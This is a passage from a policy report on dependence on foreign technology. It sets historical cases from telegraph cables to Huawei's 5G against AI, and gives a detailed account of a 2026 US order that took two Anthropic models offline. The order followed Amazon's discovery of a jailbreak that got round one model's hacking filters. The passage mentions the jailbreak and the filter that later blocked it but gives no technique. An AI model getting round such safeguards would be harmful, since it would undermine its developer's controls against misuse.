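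Downloading a model therefore moves much of the dependence to chips, where a cut-off takes far longer to do harm. The hospital also needs somebody to keep publishing better models. If Moonshot stopped, the hospital could still use its current model, but it would gradually fall behind.

### When Huawei lost Google's services

Huawei's phone business shows that a company can keep using open-source software and still suffer from losing the proprietary services built on it. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to provide it with technology. Huawei could still use Android, Google's phone operating system, because it is open source, but its new models could not include Google's app store, Maps, Gmail or YouTube. They also lacked the background software that many other companies' apps use for notifications, location and payments.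 Phones already on the market kept all of this. The Mate 30, released in September 2019, was Huawei's first flagship without it.

Customers in China lost very little, because Google's app store was not available there and they already used Chinese apps. Canalys, a market research firm, estimated that Huawei shipped 66% more phones in China in the third quarter of 2019 than a year earlier. Abroad, its shipments fell by 27% in the year to the second quarter of 2020. China then accounted for more than 70% of its phone sales.

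The pandemic makes that 27% hard to interpret. Samsung's worldwide shipments fell by 30% over the same period, even though it still had Google's services. Huawei could also keep selling older models with Google's apps, which limited the damage. The effect of losing Google's services is even harder to isolate after September 2020, when another American rule stopped TSMC from making Huawei's processors. Huawei sold its cheaper Honor brand that November, and its phone sales soon collapsed in China too. The contrast between Huawei's sales in China and in other markets before the chip rule took effect is better evidence than the later fall in total sales.

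Huawei announced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019 and brought it to phones in June 2021. At first it could run Android apps, so users did not have to wait for developers to write new ones. HarmonyOS NEXT dropped that support in October 2024, and developers had to make separate versions of their apps. By then Huawei had enough users to make the extra work worthwhile. Counterpoint Research estimated that HarmonyOS had 17% of Chinese phone sales in the first quarter of 2024, just ahead of Apple's iOS.

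Huawei took about five years to get that far, even with a very large home market and Chinese apps that its customers already wanted. A phone maker in a smaller country would have had neither. Abroad, HarmonyOS has not become a serious rival to Android. Similarly, a country with an open-weight model could have a capable core technology but no access to the office software, app stores and data connections that make it useful.

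### Agents and the growing ties

A hospital can fairly easily replace an AI assistant that only summarises notes. If the assistant also books scans and orders medicines, it needs permission to use those systems, and the hospital has to test what a new model would do with each permission. As agents spread, their connections to tools and the security approvals they need will therefore probably make models harder to replace. Stored memory will also matter more, because after a year an agent may have recorded how each department handles unusual cases. If the hospital could not export that memory, a replacement would have to learn this again.

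Other barriers to switching should weaken. An AI agent can rewrite prompts for a new model and run the tests, although doctors would still have to judge the difficult cases. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data, lets different models use the same connections. Anthropic published it in 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. The protocol reduces the work of reconnecting an agent but does not determine which systems the agent may access.

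The companies that own the applications make many of the decisions about which models customers use. Microsoft, for example, controls much of the software in which ministries keep their email and documents. In 2025 it added Claude to its Copilot assistant, which had relied on OpenAI's models, so some customers could change models without leaving Microsoft. Competition between models may do little to reduce dependence if they all reach the customer through the same application. A government that worries only about where its models come from could overlook its dependence on the application.

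Better evidence should be obtainable, because developers regularly retire old models and customers then have to choose again. Cloud companies could publish how many of those customers stay with the same developer, how many switch to a rival and how long the move takes. Researchers could also use the companies' records from June 2026, when an American order took Anthropic's best models offline, to see how quickly firms found substitutes and whether they returned to Anthropic. To study agents, researchers could move the same working system between two closed models and an open one, then count the hours spent on prompts, tools, memory and approvals. If approvals took most of the time, governments could reduce lock-in more by assessing backup models in advance than by funding new ones.

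## What happened to earlier dependents in computing and telecoms?

The evidence on switching AI chips, clouds and models covers a few years at most, so this section looks at older technologies, which have a longer record. In the six cases below, people relied on foreign technology that the supplier's government could withhold, degrade or use to watch them. In most cases, they tried to end that dependence decades ago.

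### Britain's telegraph cables

Before the First World War, Germany sent much of its overseas traffic through submarine telegraph cables run by companies in London. The historian Ahvenainen puts the British share of the world's cables at about 80% until the war. According to StudyLight's *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*, an encyclopaedia article from the early 1920s, British companies had 130,000 of 298,000 nautical miles of cable in 1921, or 44%. The gap is partly because the American company Western Union took over Britain's Atlantic cables in 1912.

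Ownership of the cable companies was a poor guide to control. Tworek (2016) points out in *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* that many of them were Anglo-American and that the British government did not run them. But it did decide who could land a cable on British soil. In the late 1890s, after ten years of negotiations, it refused a German-American cable, which had to go through the Azores instead. The German government responded by paying for wireless telegraphy. Its contracts supplied 70 to 80% of the early revenue of Telefunken, founded in 1903, and by 1914 Telefunken's stations linked Berlin to colonies in Africa and the Pacific.

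On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war, the British cable ship *Alert* cut the cables between Germany and the United States (Ashdown, *CS Alert*, 2021). Those cables had carried 826,000 messages the year before. According to the historian Dunley, about a third of American newspaper stories on the crisis came from Germany in the weeks before the war. Over the following year, Allied sources supplied 70% of front-page war stories, and the share that came directly from Germany never exceeded 4%. Britain also read the commercial messages on its cables and used them to seize cargoes and blacklist firms that traded with the enemy.

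Denying Germany its own cables made surveillance easier, though denial usually ends it. Germany had to send its telegrams to the Americas through neutral countries or over cables that crossed enemy territory, as the US Department of Defense's *The Zimmermann Telegram* explains. In January 1917 British codebreakers intercepted an offer from the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, to help Mexico recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona if it joined a war against the United States. To make the interception look like a leak, London released the copy that Germany's embassy in Washington had forwarded to Mexico. The United States declared war on 6 April. The Foreign Office Historians' *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017) quotes the view that no other codebreaking success had such large consequences, though the United States had already broken off relations over Germany's submarine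 campaign.

Germany's wireless fallback worked, but not well. In early 1915, about a tenth of the transmissions from Nauen, outside Berlin, failed to reach the United States. By October 1916, German wireless news was reaching about 2,000 American newspapers, but Tworek's *Wireless Telegraphy* (2014) finds that it did little to change neutral opinion. Anyone with a receiver could pick up the signals, and Britain had a copy of the German navy's codebook.

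From 1916, German officials planned a worldwide network with four large stations in neutral countries, at an estimated cost of two to three million marks. They hid their role in China behind a Danish engineer, who eventually passed the contract to a Japanese firm to keep it from a British one. The stations in Java never communicated properly with the German station at Nauen before the war ended.

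Germany also lost the cables themselves at Versailles. The Allies credited it with about 53.2 million gold marks for them against reparations, according to the US State Department's *Annex VII*. Shortwave radio finally broke the cable companies' hold in the 1920s and 1930s, and by then nobody needed Germany's old network to avoid depending on those companies.

### France and the American supercomputers

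In the early 1960s IBM dominated the French computer market, and in 1964 the American company General Electric bought control of Machines Bull, France's largest computer maker. France's atomic energy commission wanted the fastest American scientific computers, from IBM and Control Data, to help design a hydrogen bomb. The companies wanted to sell them, but the American government opposed an independent French nuclear force. National Security Action Memorandum 294, a presidential directive of April 1964, required officials to block exports that would significantly help such a force, and they withheld licences for the machines.

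President de Gaulle's government approved the Plan Calcul in July 1966. It set up a research institute, now called Inria, and merged several small firms into a national champion, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII). CII's first large computers were American designs that it built under licence.

The refusal delayed France's hydrogen bomb by a few years at most. France tested one in August 1968, and trouble finding a workable design had probably held its physicists back more than slow computers had.

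CII did much worse than the physicists. The state gave it several hundred million francs in its first five years, at about five francs to the dollar, while IBM had spent about five billion dollars on one family of machines, the System/360. Public bodies bought from CII, but few private customers would give up their IBM software. In 1973 it joined Siemens and Philips in a European group called Unidata. Two years later the French government pulled out and chose to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, with about 1.2 billion francs in new subsidies over four years. Honeywell-Bull was the American-controlled successor to Machines Bull, whose sale to Americans had helped start the plan.

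Some of the money had lasting results. Inria's researchers built Cyclades, an experimental network that sent data in independent packets, an approach that influenced the design of the internet. France still backs Bull, and in 2025 the state agreed to buy its supercomputer business for up to 410 million euros.

### The Soviet bloc and COCOM

The Soviet Union could not freely buy American computers. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which met in Paris and eventually included most of NATO and Japan. Its members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian products with military uses. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed product to the Soviet bloc.

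Soviet engineers had designed good computers, including the fast BESM-6, but many of the country's models were incompatible with each other and had little software. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, over the objections of the BESM-6's designer, Sergei Lebedev, and in 1969 its allies agreed to share the work. A compatible machine could run programs that IBM and its customers had already written, which the bloc could get without paying. CUDA compatibility appeals to chipmakers today because it would likewise let their chips run existing software.

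The first copies appeared in about 1972, roughly seven years after IBM began delivering the originals. By then IBM had moved on to the System/370, so the bloc's engineers started copying that. They built more than 15,000 mainframes in all, which kept ministries and factories running without Western suppliers. But they never caught up, and the copying took engineers away from developing their own designs. When trade opened up around 1990, customers bought Western computers.

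It is hard to say how much of that lag COCOM caused. Central planning gave Soviet factories little reason to make reliable parts, and they would have struggled even with free access to Western machines. Companies also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet navy with computer-controlled milling equipment that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that export controls were costing the American economy about 9.3 billion dollars a year. COCOM closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member decide for itself what to license.

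### American encryption rules

In the 1990s, people around the world relied on American browsers and office software to keep their messages private. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and for most of the decade companies could generally export only products with short keys. The limit was usually 40 bits, while American customers could have 128-bit keys.

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key in eight days using around 120 idle computers. With the same machines, a 128-bit key would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long, far longer than the age of the universe.

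The short keys were meant to let American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages. The export version of Lotus Notes, an office program, used 64-bit keys but gave the National Security Agency 24 of the bits, so the agency had only 40 to guess. Swedish officials who used the program for confidential work learned of this in 1997.

Foreign users could easily get encryption despite the export rules, because any good programmer can turn the mathematics into software. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. The rules did not cover printed books, so its supporters later published the code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. An Australian, Eric Young, wrote a free encryption library that became OpenSSL, which much of the web still uses. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products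 from 35 countries outside the United States.

American companies complained that the restrictions were losing them sales without protecting anyone, and by 2000 Washington had dropped most of them. In October 2000 it chose a Belgian design as its own new encryption standard. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that controls on software fail partly because the people who know how to write it can move. The restrictions still left some damage, because many programs kept the old weak ciphers for compatibility. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make browsers and websites use them.

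### GPS and its rivals

The United States has let anyone use its GPS satellites free of charge since the 1980s. The civilian signal was accurate only to about 100 metres until May 2000, when Washington stopped degrading it. Ships, aircraft, banks and telephone networks came to depend on it anyway. A retired Chinese colonel has claimed that a GPS disruption sent missiles astray during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, though nobody has confirmed this.

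Europe responded by building its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. The United States objected, partly because the new signal could overlap with one the US military planned to use, and the two sides settled the dispute with an agreement in 2004. Private investors were supposed to pay most of the cost of the satellites, but they wanted more guarantees than governments would give, and in 2007 the EU took over the project with 3.4 billion euros of public money. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, eight years late, and had cost about 10 billion euros by 2020.

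China first tried to join Galileo. It promised 200 million euros in 2003, found that Europe would not give it access to the sensitive parts, and put its effort into its own system, BeiDou, which has covered the whole world since 2020. Russia revived GLONASS, its Soviet-era system.

All three substitutes work, so the United States could no longer leave another major power without satellite navigation by switching off GPS. But hardly anyone has stopped using GPS. An ordinary phone receives signals from several systems at once. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, most people didn't notice because their devices kept using the other systems.

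Britain fared worse. It had put about 1.2 billion pounds into Galileo, which Europe built to avoid relying on an ally, but lost access to the encrypted service for governments and armed forces after voting to leave the EU. Ministers considered a British system at an estimated three to five billion pounds, but dropped the idea in 2020.

### Huawei in 5G networks

By the late 2010s, British mobile operators used a great deal of Huawei equipment, as did many small companies in rural America, where its low prices mattered most. There is no public evidence that Beijing ever used this equipment to shut down or spy on a British or American network. From 2010, a centre in Banbury overseen by British intelligence examined Huawei's products. It found serious security flaws, which officials attributed to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese state.

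In January 2020, British ministers decided that Huawei could supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the country's 5G networks. In May, the United States restricted the company's chip supply, and British experts said they could no longer vouch for equipment built from unfamiliar parts. The government reversed its decision in July. Operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of the year and must remove what they have by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that the year's decisions would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

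In 2020, the US Congress set aside 1.9 billion dollars for small operators to "rip and replace" equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The operators' approved costs came to nearly 5 billion. The regulator could at first pay only about 40% of each claim, and Congress did not cover the remaining 3.08 billion until December 2024. As a result, some operators had to keep running equipment for four years after the government had declared it a threat.

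Neither country had a large equipment maker of its own. Most of the business went to Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. This relieved the worry about China but left operators with fewer suppliers to bargain with.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Did denial work? | Did dependence last? | Did a national substitute succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph cables | Yes, throughout the war | Until shortwave radio | Partly; wireless was unreliable and easy to intercept |
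| France | For a few years at most | Yes | No |
| Soviet bloc | It probably lengthened the lag | Yes, on IBM's designs | In numbers, but never in quality |
| Encryption | No | No | Yes, mostly without state help |
| GPS | Largely untested | In part; most devices use several systems | Yes, in Europe, China and Russia |
| Huawei | The supplier never tried it | No, at a high price | No; allied suppliers filled the gap |

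Denial was most effective when it came suddenly and the target had only a weak alternative. Britain kept Germany off the main routes to America for the whole war. Denial mostly just delayed states that had years to prepare. Encryption was an exception, because one copy abroad was enough to defeat the controls.

Dependence usually continued for years after the decision to end it. Europe took about 15 years to go from political approval of Galileo to a working service. Britain will have taken more than seven years to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, even though Ericsson and Nokia were ready to sell replacement equipment.

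The substitutes did best where users did not have to give anything up. A phone that receives Galileo still receives GPS, so Europe never had to persuade anyone to leave the American system. A French insurer that bought from CII, however, had to abandon its IBM programs. The Soviet Union avoided that problem by copying IBM and could order its factories to use the result, but this tied the bloc to a design that IBM kept improving. Common standards can help for the same reason. Before 1912, Marconi's wireless sets did not exchange messages with Telefunken's, and German officials feared a British monopoly. In 1912 an international conference required all sets to work together, and much of the fear subsided without anyone building a new network.

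Galileo only had to be available as a backup to weaken an American threat to withdraw GPS, as the models of Clayton and colleagues would suggest.

These six famous cases can mislead, however, because historians have written far more about the cables Britain cut and the computers Washington withheld than about the many countries that ran their tax offices on IBM machines for forty years without trouble. Huawei's case partly corrects this bias, since the feared harm was never publicly established, yet removing the equipment still cost billions. German fears also went beyond the evidence. Before the war, Germany's generals were sure that Marconi and the British government were building a wireless monopoly together, when the two had fallen out and the Admiralty had cancelled a contract.

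### Where AI differs

Open-weight models resemble the encryption programs of the 1990s in that no government can recall the files once they are abroad. But those programs ran on any office computer, while Kimi K3 needs dozens of accelerators. Models also become outdated faster. AES, the Belgian-designed cipher that the US government chose in 2000, is still secure and in use, whereas a model from 2024 is already well behind. Copying a model is therefore useful to a country but doesn't end its dependence for long, and the old argument that software controls always fail is only partly true of AI.

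That difference in pace affects the other cases too. In 1920 the British government was negotiating to pay 570,000 pounds for an Atlantic cable first laid in 1874. Navigation satellites last for a decade or more, far longer than AI chips stay competitive. Galileo largely involved building one system and then maintaining it, and Europe still finished eight years late. EuroStack's proposed budget is about thirty times what Galileo had cost by 2020, and the technology it bought would become outdated much faster. CII and the Soviet copies look like closer precedents for a domestic chip industry, and neither is encouraging.

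The American government owns GPS and charges nothing for it, so it would lose no fees by switching it off. Private companies supply almost all AI. Woodward and Rogoyski think this makes promises of access even less believable, because a company owes duties to its shareholders and creditors as well as its government. But private ownership can also help keep access open. American software firms had foreign sales to protect in the 1990s, and their lobbying helped end the encryption rules. Anthropic and Amazon have the same interest in keeping foreign customers connected. That interest did not prevent the cut-off in June 2026, but it may have helped to shorten it.

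Hosted models also give a supplier's government a kind of control that COCOM never had. COCOM restricted machines and blueprints, but a computer smuggled to Moscow kept working for years. The supplier of a hosted model can shut it off in minutes and can see every request that customers send. The closest precedent is the telegraph cables of 1914, which could also be cut off and monitored. Chips that a customer already owns are more like the smuggled computer.

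Singh and Sengupta are more hopeful. They think AI could follow the path of electricity grids and the internet, which both began largely under state control and grew into international networks that no single country runs. However, the internet is weak evidence that such networks protect countries from foreign power, since the US government still demanded data from American companies as the internet grew.

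## Do suppliers cut customers off, and what follows?

On 12 June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to disable its two best models for every customer in the world. Before 2026, a sceptic could have cited GPS and Huawei's equipment to dismiss the danger to hosted AI. The feared shutdown of GPS never happened, and the public record shows no shutdown of Huawei's equipment.

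### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, three days earlier. Fable was for the general public and had filters to block requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer filters and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in important software.

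Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells its models. Amazon's researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round Fable's filters, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that other technology executives also warned the administration.

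The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company got. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks early on 12 June in which the government tried to get the company to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source describes a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script was sending Fable a request every minute, recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m. Anthropic therefore had at least a few hours' notice, while customers' only notice was the company's announcement that evening.

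The letter's licence requirement applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so Americans lost access too. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter let selected partners use Mythos again. These were over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable began to return the next day. Glasswing's foreign partners waited longer. Supplying them no longer required a licence, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when to give them access.

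### Disputed motives

Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The law firm Mayer Brown writes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the letter relied partly on a rule meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department had never before used that rule to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

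Anthropic later tried to reproduce Amazon's findings with weaker models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several of them found the same software flaws. It also reports that all eight models it names for a second test could write the one working attack in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, China already had what the order withheld from it. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, noted in July that it remained unclear whether any third party had validated the claims about the jailbreak.

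Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists three explanations that people were giving for the order:

- the jailbreak itself;
- Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission;
- a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon that had begun earlier in the year.

The jailbreak is the explanation that best fits the timing. The order came a day after Jassy's call, and the government relented once Anthropic had blocked the technique. The quarrel probably did not help Anthropic, but OpenAI had no such quarrel, and officials still asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI agreed, whereas the White House adviser David Sacks claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix or withdraw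 Fable (Fortune, 2026). That refusal may explain why the government gave Anthropic an order but only made a request of OpenAI.

None of these explanations involves a demand on an ally. British and German users lost Fable because of a dispute between the US government and an American company, and no concession by their own governments would have ended it. Leverage such as ASML's machines may deter a deliberate threat against allies, but it protects them less when officials are not thinking about them.

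### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government early access to powerful new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. Some of this extended work already under way. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

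The new filter also blocks some of customers' harmless coding requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. In its June statement, Anthropic described this as its own policy, but an economist in a later Financial Times article attributes the retention rules to the Trump administration. Either way, a foreign ministry that uses Fable leaves a month of its queries where American investigators could seek them under the CLOUD Act.

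### What allies said and did

Fable had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it. But *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access. Software that automatically adopts a supplier's newest model was especially exposed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check their data rules and promises to customers before sending work to another model, so even a customer with a substitute might have had to wait.

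The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded by challenging Washington to find "a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a cut-off seriously and that no alternative was ready.

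Governments' actions were milder. The EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, the American partnership on AI supply chains, when the order came. It still joined that month, along with Germany, the Netherlands and Greece, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency had negotiated access to Mythos 5 only days before the order. In July the Commission published a plan that includes more secure arrangements for access to advanced AI, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. More than 100 American and allied security experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions.

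The German Marshall Fund also points to French and German intelligence agencies that replaced the American data company Palantir with European suppliers. France announced its change in June, but the order is unlikely to have caused it, because agencies rarely choose such a system within weeks. The EU's proposed cloud law came out nine days before the order, so it cannot be a response to it. In the short term, then, Europe mostly sought better guarantees of access, which is closer to managed dependence than to building a domestic stack.

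### Did customers leave?

The most detailed usage figures come from OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic at 19.1% in the week before Fable's release, 20.7% in the week that included both the release and the order, and 17.6% in the last week of June. The paper concludes that Anthropic lost business mainly to GLM-5.2, a cheap Chinese open-weight model.

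The figures support a much weaker conclusion. Total traffic grew by a third over those weeks, so the weekly volume handled by Anthropic's models rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens before Fable existed to about 5.6 trillion in the last week of June. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June and would have attracted users even without a ban. The analysis also counts GLM's earlier share as zero, although its own daily figures for an older GLM model imply a share of nearly 2%.

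The Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that the order was the main reason Anthropic's growth slowed in June. Growth then recovered, with annualised revenue rising from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. By August, Fable accounted for only about 11% of what 70,000 companies spent on Anthropic's tools. Analysts and investors blamed its high price more than the risk of another ban. But these companies were American and had less reason to fear an order aimed at foreigners. A few large foreign contracts lost or never signed would barely show in these totals.

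The earlier ministry example helps explain why so few customers left. At 2 million euros a day, a 19-day cut-off would cost the ministry 38 million, compared with 180 million for a 90-day one. Moving to a domestic supplier for an extra 20 million would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a 19-day cut-off within five years were above about 53%, compared with 11% for a 90-day one. For the ten-day standby system, the threshold would rise from 3% to about 28%. A ministry using Opus 4.8 would have lost nothing. But nobody knew in June how long the ban would last. The forecasting firm FutureSearch gave 22 July as its median date for Fable's return, three weeks later than the actual date.

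### ZTE, the prosecutor and the refinery

A longer cut-off can halt a company's main business. In 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, admitted illegally shipping American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE relied on American chips and software, and within four weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped.

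President Trump then intervened, saying that too many Chinese jobs were at stake. ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted outside compliance monitors for ten years. The ban ended after about three months. Officials presented the ban as law enforcement, but Trump linked ZTE's rescue to a larger trade deal, so it is hard to say whether the pressure served law enforcement or trade negotiations.

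The International Criminal Court case is smaller and more disputed. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Fortune (2026) traces Europe's fear of a "kill switch" to this episode. Microsoft says it never stopped or suspended its services to the court and was in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. In both accounts Khan lost his service, but it is unclear who made the final decision. The court later chose openDesk, a German open-source package, to replace Microsoft's office software.

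In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Nayara said Microsoft had acted without notice and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. It sued in Delhi and began using an Indian email provider. Microsoft restored the services after about eight days, before the court could rule. The American company had cut off an Indian customer because of European law, at a time when European governments were worried that Washington would have American suppliers cut them off.

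### When companies decide for themselves

Companies also cut customers off without a government order. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China and other countries it does not serve that it would block their access to its models in about two weeks. Chinese rivals quickly offered them free credits and help with switching. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority owners in China, wherever those companies operated, citing legal and security risks. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

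Suppliers can withdraw services because of commercial rivalry or alleged misuse. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the coding start-up Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. That September, Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

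Firms therefore cut customers off more readily than one would expect from a simple profit calculation. However, the customers in these cases posed legal, political or competitive risks that an ordinary hospital would not.

The American government has also faced restrictions set by a company. Froman writes that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. By June the two sides were fighting separate cases in federal courts in Washington and California, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*.

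Fortune (2026) reports that three months after the label, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Up to a third could therefore still have been running on them, even though few customers have more money or a stronger wish to leave, and the Pentagon had good reason to make the move sound quick. Federal agencies were also among the first to regain access to Mythos in late June, so part of the government still wanted the best model from a supplier that another part had blacklisted.

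### How the cut-offs compare

| Case | Who decided | Warning | Duration | Legal remedy | Concession | Moves to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US government; Anthropic extended it to Americans | Hours for Anthropic, almost none for customers | 19 days for Fable | A customer sued, then dropped the case | New filter and closer cooperation, from Anthropic | Calls for European AI, little measured switching |
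| ZTE, 2018 | US government | A suspended ban since 2017 | About three months | Settlement | Fine, new board, monitors | Stronger Chinese push for domestic chips |
| Court prosecutor, 2025 | US sanctions; final decision disputed | Disputed | No known return | None that restored the account | None known | Court chose German software |
| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft, because of EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | About eight days | Nayara sued; service returned before a ruling | None known | Indian email provider |
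| Chinese users, 2024 and 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | About two weeks from OpenAI; Anthropic's rule applied at once | Indefinite | None known | None sought | Chinese models |

The two clear concessions came from companies that could meet the government's demands and had a lot to lose by refusing. The court's prosecutor would have had to abandon the cases he had brought to satisfy Washington, and sanctions that affected his email did not make him do so.

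Courts have so far given customers little protection. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, asked a federal judge on 23 June to strike down the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Nayara's case ended similarly. A lawsuit may get a supplier or government to restore service sooner, but if the case ends there, no judge rules on whether the next cut-off would be lawful. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Anthropic's customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy either.

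### Threats that nobody carries out

A cut-off usually becomes public, but a successful threat may never do so. Suppose a government quietly threatens 100 customers. Ninety give in, and it cuts off the other ten. The threats worked nine times out of ten, but the public sees only the ten cut-offs and might conclude that such threats do not work. The public would have seen the same thing if the government had made only ten threats and all of them had failed.

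OpenAI's conduct in June hints that some pressure on customers never becomes public. Officials may not have mentioned an export order when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, but the company had just seen one. This case is known because OpenAI announced it, but a foreign ministry that dropped a policy after a private warning might prefer to keep quiet.

Europe's proposed cloud law shows how hard it is to detect this influence. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* attributes the plan to alarm at the prospect of a cut-off, which suggests that potential threats drive customers away. But Nolan reports that the economist Cristina Caffarra, founder of the EuroStack Industry Initiative, told another outlet that the Commission had weakened the plan under pressure from Washington. If both are right, Europe's fear of dependence led to the proposal, but its dependence also limited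 how far the proposal went.

The absence of a worse case is only weak evidence that one is unlikely. Commercial cloud services have existed for about 20 years, and there is no public record of an American order that cut an allied government off from all of them. If the chance of such an order were 14% a year, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 20 years. A 14% annual chance means a chance of more than 50% over five years, well above the ministry's 11% threshold for a 90-day cut-off. The record is also consistent with a chance close to zero. The calculation assumes the chance is the same every year, although Washington's willingness to restrict its allies' access to technology has plainly changed since 2025.

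## Have export controls slowed China or hastened its independence?

Supporters of withholding technology predict that export controls leave Chinese companies with much less computing power than they would otherwise have, and that Chinese models fall behind as a result. They would be wrong if Huawei's output approached Nvidia's, or if Chinese developers matched the best American models with the few chips they had. Supporters of spreading technology predict, as Jensen Huang did, that controls make China independent sooner. They would be wrong if Chinese companies still relied mainly on foreign chips years later, or would have dropped American chips just as quickly without controls.

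Both predictions could come true at once, because a country can make nearly all of its own AI chips and still have too few of them.

### Where Huawei's chips come from

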